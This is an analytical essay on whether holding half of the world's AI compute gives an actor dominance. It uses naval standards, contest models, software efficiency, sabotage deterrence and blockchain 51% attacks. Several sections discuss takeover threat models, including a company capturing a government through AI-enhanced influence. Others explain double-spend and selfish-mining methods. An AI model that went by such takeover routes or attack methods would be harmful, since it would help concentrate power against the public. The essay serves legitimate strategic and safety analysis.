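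No rule gives the holder of most AI chips authority over the rest. If one company had 60% of the world's compute, a company with 10% could still train models, sell them and use them against the leader. Some blockchains do have a majority rule in their software. The treaty in *AI 2027* creates a loosely similar rule, but only after the US and Chinese governments agree to install chips that enforce it.

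In voting, the line is at half because somebody wrote it into the rules. The closest equivalent for AI in general would be a direct contest of strength, perhaps a long campaign of cyberattacks in which the side with more AI labour reliably wins. Even then, the attacker might need far more compute than the defender, or far less, so there is no reason to expect the result to change at exactly half.

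### What navies measured

Fleets are in some ways a closer comparison than shareholders, because no law makes the weaker navy give way. Britain's two-power standard required a fleet at least as strong as the next two combined. A minister recently traced the standard to the Naval Defence Act of 1889, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Minister rules out two power standard for Royal Navy*. In Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, Lord George Hamilton, who ran the Admiralty, told Parliament that the act's building programme would meet the standard by 1894.

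Britain could meet the standard with less than half of the major powers' combined naval strength. In a debate in May 1889, according to Hansard, an MP quoted the tonnage of armoured ships expected by April 1890: 311,000 for Britain, 184,000 for France, 100,000 for Italy and 73,000 for Russia. On those figures, Britain had about 47% of the four countries' total. That was nearly 10% more than France and Italy together, but less than France, Italy and Russia combined.

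The share a country needs to meet a two-power standard depends on how many rivals it has. It needs half of the total against two equal rivals, but only two sevenths, or 29%, against five.

By 1908 the government had a stricter definition. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, confirmed in Hansard (1908) that it meant having 10% more capital ships (the largest warships) than the next two strongest powers combined. Eleven days later, also in Hansard, he equated this margin with complete command of the sea against any "reasonably possible combination of Powers", but only "under existing conditions". His claim therefore depended on a judgement about which countries might actually become allies.

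That judgement could go out of date. In Hansard's *Naval Defence Two Power Standard*, a speaker defending the policy conceded that combinations of powers shift from time to time, and said of the strength Britain needed, "you may express it by any formula you please". Hansard's *Two Power Navy Standard* records that MPs later pressed Asquith on whether his definition still applied to the two next strongest powers wherever they were, and that one asked him to consider dropping the standard altogether.

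A criterion of half of world naval strength would be a closer precedent for the majority threshold. The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson, who estimated the sizes of the major navies from the age of discovery onwards, are sometimes credited with using one to identify the leading power, but that attribution is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence. In *The Non-global Powers*, Modelski and Thompson (1988) explain that they had identified the successive world powers in their theory from the outset, and that they expected the data to show Britain leading in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. A cutoff that picked out those countries would help classify them, but it wouldn't show that a leader becomes dangerous at that point.

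Their theory is also more favourable to concentrated power than the majority threshold is. Mandle (2025), who draws on it, describes a world leader as a state that uses superior, though not necessarily overwhelming, military and economic abilities to keep the peace after a global war. Britain likewise adopted the two-power standard as a target for its own security, though a rival such as France might have seen the same ratio as a danger.

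For AI compute, the two-power standard is easier to meet than a majority. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e, while Microsoft and Amazon, the next two owners, had about 6 million between them. To exceed their combined total by Asquith's 10% margin, with everyone else's holdings unchanged, Google would have needed about 6.6 million, or 31% of the enlarged world total. Whether that gave Google dominance comparable to command of the sea would depend on whether its other rivals joined Microsoft and Amazon.

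## Does dominance need a majority, and is a majority enough?

An actor with less than half of the world's AI compute could prevail over everyone else if its rivals stayed divided, if it had better software, or if it devoted more of its chips to the contest. An actor with more than half could still fail, because its chips might be busy with customers' work, its suppliers might cut it off, its rivals might sabotage its data centres, or a government might step in. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far several of these factors move the threshold away from half.

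### When rivals stay divided

Economists often describe a conflict with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied the idea to wars, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits. In the most common version, which Gordon Tullock developed, side i commits resources Cᵢ, and its chance of winning is:

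chance of i = Cᵢ^m ÷ (C₁^m + C₂^m + … + Cₙ^m)

The exponent m measures how much a lead in resources improves a side's chance of winning. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), Hirshleifer called it the decisiveness parameter. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. If m is above 1, the largest side's chance is greater than its share, and it approaches certainty as m grows.

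The majority threshold is literally true only in that limit, where an actor facing a united opposition goes from certain defeat with a 49% share to certain victory with 51%. With an m of 2, the same increase in share raises its chance of winning from 48% to 52%.

Suppose one actor has 40% of the world's compute, and the rest belongs either to a single bloc or to five separate rivals with 12% each. If m is 2, the actor's chance of winning against the bloc is 40² ÷ (40² + 60²), or 1,600 ÷ 5,200, which is 31%. Its chance against the five rivals is 40² ÷ (40² + 5 × 12²), or 1,600 ÷ 2,320, which is 69%.

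| m | 40% holder's chance against a united 60% | Against five rivals with 12% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 23% | 88% |

Division hurts the rivals only when m is above 1, which is also when they have most reason to unite. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, studied contests among three players and found that two will ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, as it does when m is above 1. The alliance tends to form between the two weaker players against the strongest.

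Other models of alliances are less reassuring. Esteban and Sákovics found that no alliance forms when the allies' efforts are perfect substitutes and they can't divide the prize, so that allies who win still have to fight each other for it. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) starts from that result and finds that alliances do form if the allies' efforts complement each other moderately.

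An alliance that only pools chips seems to have poor prospects, because one ally's H100e does much the same work as another's. An alliance between a company with many chips and one with an excellent model would have better prospects. Rivals who only want to stop the leader also have an advantage, because they would all benefit from stopping it and wouldn't have to divide that benefit.

A 40% holder that beats five separate rivals doesn't have dominance in the strict sense, because the five could have combined and probably won. But if they never combine, they still lose. Its 69% chance of winning is also a poor basis for trying to overpower the world. For a 90% chance with an m of 2, an actor would need about 57% of the compute against five equal rivals, and 75% against a united bloc. Both figures are above half, so this model gives as much reason to doubt that a bare majority is enough as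 to doubt that dominance needs one.

There seems to be no estimate of the exponent m for a contest fought mainly with AI. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show that theorists can derive the formula from several starting points, which makes it more credible but doesn't determine the value of m.

It may not even be the right kind of formula. Hirshleifer thought it suited conflicts under idealised conditions, with full information and nowhere to hide. For messier conflicts he proposed a version that depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

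chance of side 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k plays much the same role as m. Suppose k is 0.02 and side 1 has 40% of the total. With a total of 100 units, side 1 has a 40% chance of winning. If the total grows to 400 and the shares stay the same, its chance drops to 17%, because the gap has grown from 20 units to 80. In Tullock's version, multiplying everyone's resources by the same number changes nobody's chances. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) treats this property as a requirement. Anyone who proposes a fixed share of a fast-growing total as a danger threshold is assuming that ratios decide the outcome.

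### Better software

Two developers with the same chips can get very different results. To account for this, researchers use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if better algorithms or data let a developer train a model to the same capability with a quarter of the compute, the developer's effective compute is four times its actual compute.

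An actor with share s and an efficiency lead e matches everyone else combined when s × e = 1 − s, so the lead it needs is:

e = (1 − s) ÷ s

An actor with 20% of world AI compute, the top of Dean's forecast range for the largest AI companies, needs software four times as efficient as its rivals'.

An efficiency multiple is easier to picture as a lead in time. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, an actor t months ahead has an efficiency lead of e = g^(t/12), so t = 12 × ln e ÷ ln g.

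| Compute share | Efficiency lead needed | Months ahead if efficiency triples each year | If it improves 6-fold | If it improves 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 24 | 15 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The three rates come from published estimates, which disagree widely. The standard figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covers 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, based on the falling price of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. The figure of 16 is a median from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study of models from 2023 to 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI got 60 when it weighted the same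 data by judgement.

Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 10, a holder of 20% of the world's AI compute would need a lead of about seven months. Epoch AI's post describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", mainly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used.

The six-month figure may be too short. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. Followers can learn from a leader's published methods or train on its model's answers, so catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. If software progress is slower at the frontier, a leader would need more than six months to build the same fourfold advantage.

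Some efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate as a 22,000-fold gain might amount to only 20-fold for very small runs. In an example Epoch AI gives from the same experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at one small scale and 26 times as efficient when the run was 30 times larger. A leader with 30% of the world's compute in a few large clusters could therefore gain more efficiency from an algorithm than ten rivals with 7% each, even if all of them knew it.

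There is also a limit to what a coalition can do with more chips and a worse model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Extra chips run more copies of the AI, but the copies can't do the humans' tasks. However much compute a developer has, its research output can't exceed:

(what its human researchers could do alone) × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

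In this formula, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, a developer whose AI can do half of the tasks can reach at most about 6 times its researchers' unaided output. If its AI can do three quarters of them, the ceiling is about 35 times. A coalition with 80% of the world's chips but the weaker AI could therefore hit its ceiling while a developer with 20% and the stronger AI was still speeding up, unless the coalition also had many more researchers.

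Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. This happened in 49% of his simulations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an explosion is possible, hardware limits won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. In Tadepalli's model, the conditions for an explosion don't depend on how many chips the developer has. If a developer with 50% of the world's AI compute could have one, so could a developer with 10%, though presumably more slowly, and tracking compute shares would not reveal it.

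The evidence on scale, however, suggests that compute shares may matter more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if a few algorithms account for most past gains, and their benefits grow with the size of the training run, then software would have improved much less without the growth in compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips might then see its software progress stall.

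### Putting more chips on research

Actors also differ in how they use their chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides one stock of compute among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer.

Suppose an actor has 20% of the world's compute and uses 60% of it for research, which is 12% of the world total. If everyone else uses a tenth of the remaining 80% for research, their research compute is 8% of the world total. The actor with a minority of the compute then has one and a half times as much research compute as all its rivals together.

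The rest of the world could conceivably devote as little as a tenth of its AI compute to research, since many AI chips are used to select advertisements and social media posts. But the rivals could easily erase the leader's advantage. If they switched one chip in twenty from other work to research, they would raise research from 10% to 15% of their compute and match the leader's 12%.

Extra research compute also speeds up progress less than proportionally. Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so a developer needs four times as much to go twice as fast, and one and a half times as much makes it about 22% faster. In his example, a developer that halves the share of its compute used for research, from 50% to 25%, takes about 22 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The delay is small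 partly because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing. Gan chose these assumptions for illustration, but if they are roughly right, devoting a larger share of compute to research is by itself a weak route to dominance unless rivals take a long time to notice.

### Does a project have to out-invent the rest of the world?

Kokotajlo discussed a threshold closely related to the majority one several years before he helped write *AI 2027*. People had told him that no single AI project could take over the world, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that it wouldn't need to innovate that fast (Kokotajlo, 2019). A decisive strategic advantage, much like dominance, is a large enough lead to take over the world. A soft takeoff, in his usage, resembles the Industrial Revolution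 but runs 10 to 100 times faster.

His argument relied on hoarding, because a leader that keeps its own discoveries secret can still use everything its rivals publish. Suppose a leader makes 15 discoveries a month and hoards them, while its rivals make 85 and publish them all. After a year the leader can use 1,200 discoveries and its rivals 1,020, although the leader made only 15% of the total.

Kokotajlo then argued that a great power with a 30-year technological lead in the industrial era could have conquered everyone else. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough. He estimated at least a 30% chance that some project could get such a lead in a soft takeoff.

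In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a project with more compute than all the others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and would be more like a coalition of states than a project. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant more compute than any other single project. Much of the dispute over the majority threshold is about which of these comparisons matters. A project that can pull ahead just by being the largest may need only 15% or 20% of the world's compute, while exceeding all the others combined takes more than half.

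Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, the leader is 180 discoveries ahead. At 85 a month, its rivals would need about two months to make those discoveries. If everyone's research sped up tenfold, they would need about six days. So when most progress comes from elsewhere and research is speeding up, a leader has to hoard discoveries faster and faster to stay the same number of months ahead.

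However, he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to take over. He didn't derive the 30% figure, so it is best read as a judgement. In the comments, a reader suggested that an actor with resources equivalent to more than half of world GDP could probably conquer the world by brute force. This resembles the majority threshold, but the reader meant it as an upper bound and expected the point of no return to come well before it.

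A leader also has to stop rivals from getting the advances it keeps to itself. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its bomb four years after the United States. AI models may be easier to copy than bombs, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute.

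Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately, and concludes that none could get ahead of the others. He notes that real releases come with a delay and that companies keep some of their research private.

If followers are only months behind, an actor with 20% of compute will struggle to gain the 6-to-15-month lead it needs to match the rest of the world. But a shorter lead still helps an actor with a larger share. A four-month lead lowers the share needed to match the rest of the world from 50% to 41% if efficiency triples each year, to 35% if it improves 6-fold, and to 28% if it improves 16-fold.

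### Majorities on paper

By the same arithmetic, a majority holder can lose its advantage to rivals with better software. A holder with 51% of the world's compute loses its advantage if the others' software is 4% more efficient, which is about two weeks of progress when efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a 60% holder loses its advantage to rivals who are about four months ahead. If efficiency improves 16-fold each year, a lead of less than two months is enough.

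Leasing chips to customers can also reduce a majority owner's share of the compute it controls. Suppose a company owns 60% of the world's AI chips and leases half of them to competing developers. Unless it breaks the leases, it directs 30% of the world's compute and its competitors direct 70%. If its other chips serve paying customers, it can switch them to its own research more easily than the leased ones, but it loses the income that pays for the next generation of chips. It might accept that loss in a short, desperate contest, but it might run out of money in one that lasts several years.

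A majority holder also has to keep buying chips to keep its majority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, and calls for the United States to make more at home. A holder whose supply was cut off could still use the chips it had, but if it started with 60% of the world's compute and the world's stock doubled, its share would fall to 30%. Suppliers might hesitate to cut off their largest customer, so whether they did would depend on who could put more pressure on them.

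### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can stop a leader without matching its compute. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none tries.

Hendrycks and colleagues see two reasons for rivals to act against a state that rushes to develop AI. The state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it could use the AI against its rivals. Rivals could respond with anything from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. To keep this deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals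 see some of what happens inside them.

This is a problem for the majority threshold because damaging a data centre is much easier than building one. A country with 5% of the world's compute and good missiles might be able to stop a country with 60%. A majority holder with its chips in a few enormous sites would be especially vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues even say that mutual sabotage already describes the AI superpowers' position.

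That may be too confident. Rivals have to notice a bid for dominance in time and be willing to risk a war over it. They can see new data centres from above, but they may not detect a software advance, and Tadepalli's explosion needs no new chips. The leader could also use its AI to sabotage smaller rivals first. *Refining MAIM*, MIRI's April 2025 reply, discusses the changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. If the threat of sabotage does work, it constrains a majority holder only while the holder can't protect its sites or strike first.

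### Courts and armies

A company with a majority of the world's AI compute would still have to obey a government that could arrest its executives and occupy its buildings. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead technologically to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. A state already has its own courts and army, so 60% of the world's AI compute may be more dangerous if a government holds it than if a company does.

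Kokotajlo replied in his review that he was imagining a company taking over the US government, not fighting it. The company would use lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, and perhaps some underhand methods. Small groups have often gained control of large institutions. A company that did this would gain control of the army without having to defeat it, and might need far less than half of the world's compute.

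Foreign armies are a separate check on dominance, and their nuclear weapons are the hardest part to overcome. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of AI-enabled military advantage, the higher of which they call a strategic monopoly. At the lower level, a state could subdue its adversaries, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a strategic monopoly, it could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps by finding every submarine or shooting down every missile. A majority of the world's compute might help a state reach either level, but it doesn't guarantee a strategic monopoly, which depends on particular inventions that may turn out to be impossible.

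### How far the line can move

Half is neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance. It is the point at which an actor matches a united opposition if everyone gets equally useful work from each unit of compute. If the actor gets a times as much useful work from each unit as its rivals do, because of better software or a greater focus on the contest, the matching share is:

1 ÷ (1 + a)

The matching share is 33% when a is 2 and 67% when a is one half. Differences of that size are quite plausible. A software lead of three to eight months would give an actor a twofold advantage, depending on whether efficiency improves 16-fold or 3-fold each year. At the matching share, the actor only equals its united rivals in effective compute. With an m of 2, it would need three times their effective compute for a 90% chance of winning, and it would still have to deal with saboteurs and armies.

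## What do majority attacks on blockchains show?

A blockchain is a shared public record, usually of payments in a digital currency such as Bitcoin. In some blockchains, an actor with more than half of the network's computing power can overrule everyone else combined. Attackers have gained majorities on several smaller currencies, and these cases give some evidence of what an actor can do with most of the computing power when a system's design makes a majority decisive.

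### How proof of work settles disputes

Bank customers trust the bank to keep an honest record of their payments. Bitcoin has no bank, so many computers around the world keep copies of its record and need a way to agree on one version. Giving each computer a vote wouldn't work, because a cheat could pretend to be a million computers.

Bitcoin relies instead on proof of work, which ties influence to the amount of computation a participant performs. Participants called miners collect recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. A miner keeps changing a small part of its block until the resulting number falls below a target. There is no known shortcut, so a miner with 20% of the network's hash power (its total guesses per second) finds about 20% of the blocks.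 The winner gets new bitcoins and fees, and the software adjusts the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes.

Each block refers to the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. When two chains conflict, miners are supposed to extend the one that took the most work to build, which is usually the longest. Everyone then ignores the payments that appear only in the other chain.

### Why the line falls at half

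This rule lets an attacker spend the same coins twice. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) describes how. The attacker pays someone, such as a currency exchange, and secretly starts a rival chain in which the same coins go back to the attacker. After the exchange hands over something in return, the attacker publishes the secret chain. If it is longer than the public chain, the network adopts it and the payment to the exchange disappears.

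To guard against this, sellers wait until miners have added several blocks after a payment, and six is a common choice. Suppose an attacker has a fraction q of the hash power and everyone else has p = 1 − q. Let a be the chance that the attacker ever gains one block on the public chain. It finds the next block with probability q and has then gained one. Otherwise it falls a block further back and must gain one twice, so:

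a = q + p × a²

The solutions are a = 1 and a = q ÷ p, and the smaller one applies. An attacker who is z blocks behind has to gain one block z times, so its chance of ever catching up is:

(q ÷ p)^z if q is less than one half, and 1 otherwise

BSV Blockchain's *Probability Analysis* quotes a formula from the paper in which Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, introduced the currency. The formula gives the probability that an attacker ever catches up with the honest chain. For an attacker who has 45% of the computing power and is six blocks behind, that probability is (0.45 ÷ 0.55)^6, or about 0.30.

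| Attacker's share of hash power | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind | Chance of reversing a payment after six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 40% | 9% | 50% |
| 45% | 30% | 77% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% |

The last column is higher because a real attacker starts its secret chain when it makes the payment. By the time the seller has seen six blocks, the attacker has usually found a few of its own. Nakamoto's full calculation allows for this. Ozisik and Levine (2017) checked it with a simulation and found one part of the model imperfect, so these figures are approximate.

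Half of the computing power is a sharp threshold only if sellers wait a long time before treating a payment as final. An attacker with 45% is still a serious threat after six blocks. If that attacker is 60 blocks behind, its chance of catching up is about 1 in 170,000, while an attacker with a majority still succeeds eventually. Waiting longer works much like raising the exponent m in the contest formula, because small differences in strength add up over a long race.

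A majority attacker may also have to wait to catch up. With 51% of the hash power, it gains on average two blocks on the honest miners for every hundred found, so it needs about 300 blocks, or two days, to make up a deficit of six. With 60% it needs about five hours. *Mitigating 51% Attacks in Blockchain Systems Through Early Detection and Checkpoint-Based Defense* (2026) warns that reaching 50% doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because success also depends on how long the attacker can keep its advantage.

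### What a majority can and can't do

A majority miner can reverse its own payments. It can also keep other people's payments out of the record by omitting them from its own blocks and refusing to build on any block that includes them. Hacking Distributed's *How a mining monopoly can attack Bitcoin* (2014) lists subtler abuses, such as charging certain users a high fee to get their payments through, or occasionally discarding a competitor's block and blaming network delays. A majority miner could even ignore all blocks but its own and collect every reward.

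But it can't spend other people's coins, because a payment needs a digital signature that only the coins' owner can produce. It also can't award itself a million new coins, because computers on the network check each block against the rules and reject any block that breaks them, however much work went into it.

Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) disputed this second limit, claiming that a majority miner could change Bitcoin's rules at any time. Commenters objected that users' computers would reject the blocks. The author replied that a majority miner could punish people until they accepted new rules. That is possible in principle, but it relies on threats, which work only if users would rather submit than leave.

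### Cheating with less than half

In *Majority is not Enough* (2013), Eyal and Sirer argued that miners could profit from breaking the rules well before they had a majority, using a strategy called selfish mining. A group of miners that finds a block keeps it secret and starts work on the next one, while everyone else wastes effort on a chain that is already out of date. If the group gets two blocks ahead, it waits until the others have nearly caught up, then publishes its chain and makes their recent blocks worthless.

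The risky moment comes when the group is only one block ahead and someone else finds a block. The group publishes at once, and the network has two chains of equal length. If a fraction γ of the other miners build on the group's block, selfish mining pays better than honest mining once the group's share exceeds:

(1 − γ) ÷ (3 − 2γ)

The threshold is one third if no other miners build on the group's block, one quarter if half do, and zero if all do. Eyal and Sirer thought a well-connected group could bring Bitcoin's threshold close to zero, and proposed a software change that would raise it to one quarter.

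Above the threshold, the group's rewards rise faster than its share. Even when no other miner builds on its block, Eyal and Sirer's formula gives a group with 40% of the hash power 48% of the rewards, and a group with 45% gets 65%. They expected other miners to join such a group for the extra income until it became a majority. On this argument, the process that leads to majority control begins when a group has a third of the hash power or less.

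Miners may care about more than next month's income, though, and the best-known majority in Bitcoin's history didn't grow quite like that.

### GHash.io, 2014

Most miners join a pool, which combines their hash power and shares out the rewards so that each gets a steadier income. When one pool, GHash.io, reached 42% of Bitcoin's hash power in January 2014, many miners began to leave, and it temporarily stopped accepting new independent mining facilities, according to CoinDesk (2014). By June it had grown again. Hacking Distributed reported that it held a majority for 12 hours, then for slightly longer, and then for about a day, with a 55% share.

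The price of bitcoin fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours and later recovered. *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014) reported no suspicious activity on the network. Hacking Distributed claimed that GHash had double-spent before it had a majority. If so, that was its only known abuse.

In July GHash promised to do all it could to stay below 40% of Bitcoin's hashrate, including asking miners to move elsewhere, as CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit* describes. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) pointed out that GHash had made a similar promise earlier in the year and broken it in June. A contributor to the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2014) objected that 40% still gave GHash a 50% chance of reversing a payment after six blocks.

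People commonly give two reasons to think such a majority is harmless: a majority miner would be foolish to destroy confidence in a currency that makes it rich, and a pool loses its power if its members leave. Many members left GHash in January, which is some evidence for the second reason, but GHash still reached a majority five months later.

### Ethereum Classic, 2019 and 2020

The first of those reasons applies only if the attacker has something to lose. The people who attacked Ethereum Classic, a smaller offshoot of the currency Ethereum, rented much of their hash power.

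On 5 January 2019 the exchange Coinbase detected an attack on Ethereum Classic. Quartz's *Ethereum Classic is under attack* (2019) reported that Coinbase first counted 88,500 double-spent coins, worth about $460,000. Perkins Coie's *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability* reports that the count later rose to 219,500 coins, worth $1.1 million. Quartz also quoted a community manager who thought it looked more like selfish mining than a majority attack. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) explains that the currency's falling price had driven miners away, so an attacker needed less hash power for a majority, and that rental services such as NiceHash made that hash power easier to get.

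Three larger attacks followed in the summer of 2020. The first began on 31 July. According to Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, the attacker used hash power that cost about $192,000 to rent and double-spent 807,260 coins worth $5.6 million. The coins were worth about 29 times the rent. On 6 August the same attacker replaced 4,236 blocks after mining in secret for 15 hours, and double-spent about $1.68 million, according to Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August*. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) reported that a third attack in late August replaced more than 7,000 blocks, around two days of mining. The attackers' exact shares of hash power are unclear, but an attacker with less than half would have had no realistic chance of replacing that many blocks.

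Attacking Bitcoin would cost far more. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, cites a 2024 estimate by Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady that a majority would cost roughly $6.77 billion. They also warn that an attacker who had bet on a fall in bitcoin's price could profit, so even someone who spent that much on a majority might not want the currency to survive.

### Qubic and Monero, 2025

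In August 2025 Qubic, another blockchain project, claimed a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed for privacy. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested the claim by identifying 13,782 blocks that Qubic had mined, including some that the network discarded. Qubic's share averaged 23% over the period they studied. It exceeded 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

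Luck could explain some of those hours, because Monero's miners find only about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with 35% of the hash power, which is close to Qubic's share in several of its busiest periods, would find at least half the blocks in roughly one of every fifteen hours.

Qubic also seems to have lost income by mining selfishly. Lee and Kim identified ten periods when it was probably doing so, with an average share of 28%. That was below Eyal and Sirer's threshold, which was close to one third because other miners hardly ever built on Qubic's blocks in a tie. Over those periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic earned 4% fewer blocks than Lee and Kim would expect from honest mining.

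The campaign still did some damage. Monero's miners had more of their blocks discarded, and the network replaced longer stretches of the record than usual. Monero's price ended the period only 1% lower, while the price of Qubic's own token fell 43%. Qubic may have wanted publicity more than mining income, and many people repeated its claim of a majority.

### How concentrated are Bitcoin's pools now?

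No Bitcoin pool has a majority today. In early October 2026, Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* listed Foundry at 26.6%, AntPool at 21.0% and F2Pool at 16.4%. The two largest had just under 48% combined, so a majority required at least three pools. Earlier in the year, Hashrate Index put Foundry at about 32% and AntPool at 15%, which was also slightly less than half combined.

These shares may understate AntPool's influence. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), by b10c, explains that some smaller pools appear to pass on AntPool's work to their miners under their own names. b10c estimated that AntPool and these partners had about 40% of the hash power in 2023 and early 2024. If the partners that b10c listed in April 2025 still work with AntPool, the group has about 32% by the October figures, and two operators, AntPool and Foundry, could form a majority with 58%.

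Foundry runs a pool for other miners and does no mining itself, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026). So, like GHash, it could lose its share if its members left.

### Does the comparison carry over to AI compute?

Nobody seems to have argued in print that a majority of AI compute would be dangerous for the same reason as a majority of hash power. The closest argument found in a search is a 2026 Fortune commentary by the founders of Gonka, a network that combines AI chips from many contributors. They argue that an open network could limit the power of the largest cloud companies, much as Bitcoin and Ethereum let thousands of independent operators take part in finance. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Bitcoin's history is also discouraging, since a few pools find most of the blocks even though anyone can mine.

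The comparison with blockchains is weakest as a reason to set the danger threshold for AI compute at half. Half matters in Bitcoin because everyone follows the chain with the most work, and a side with more than half of the hash power can reliably build that chain. The other side's chain then becomes worthless. An AI developer with 45% of the world's compute would keep its models, customers and discoveries even if a rival had 55%. Better software could also make up for the developer's smaller share of compute, but it can't make up for a smaller share of hash power, because hash power is the rate at which miners make guesses and every guess has the same chance of success.

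Shares of hash power are also much easier to measure than shares of AI compute. Bitcoin pools usually label their blocks, so anyone can count them, though AntPool's possible partners still make the count uncertain by ten percentage points or more. Monero hides who mined each block, so testing Qubic's claim took months of investigation. AI compute has no comparable public record, so a dispute over whether a company had 48% or 52% of the total would be very hard to settle.

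The attacks on Ethereum Classic were cheap because the currency was small compared with the market for hash power, so an attacker could rent enough outside machines to outnumber the regular miners for a few hours. Someone who wanted half of the world's AI compute would have no larger pool of chips to rent from. They would have to rent from the hyperscalers, which would have plenty of time to refuse. The comparison does hold on a smaller scale. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 suggests that a developer with modest holdings of its own could gain a temporary lead over a few rivals by renting.

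Members of a mining pool own their machines and take them when they leave, whereas a cloud company keeps its chips when customers leave, so it loses income but not its share of compute ownership. A developer that rents most of its compute is more like GHash, because the owners can eventually withdraw the machines. An alliance of governments that counted its members' compute together would also be like a pool, because its majority would end if the alliance broke up.

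Majority attacks on blockchains can also be partly reversed. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) reports that four of the attacks observed on the currency Bitcoin Gold appeared to be retaliation, in which a victim mined a still longer chain to restore the original payment. Users can also punish an attacker by adopting new software. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) suggests that fear of this punishment is one reason why majority attacks on Ethereum were rare or non-existent. If the new software used a different puzzle, it could make the attacker's specialised machines useless. Nobody could disable a majority holder's AI chips this way, and people couldn't undo a war or a seizure of government by agreeing to return to an earlier state, as blockchain users can.

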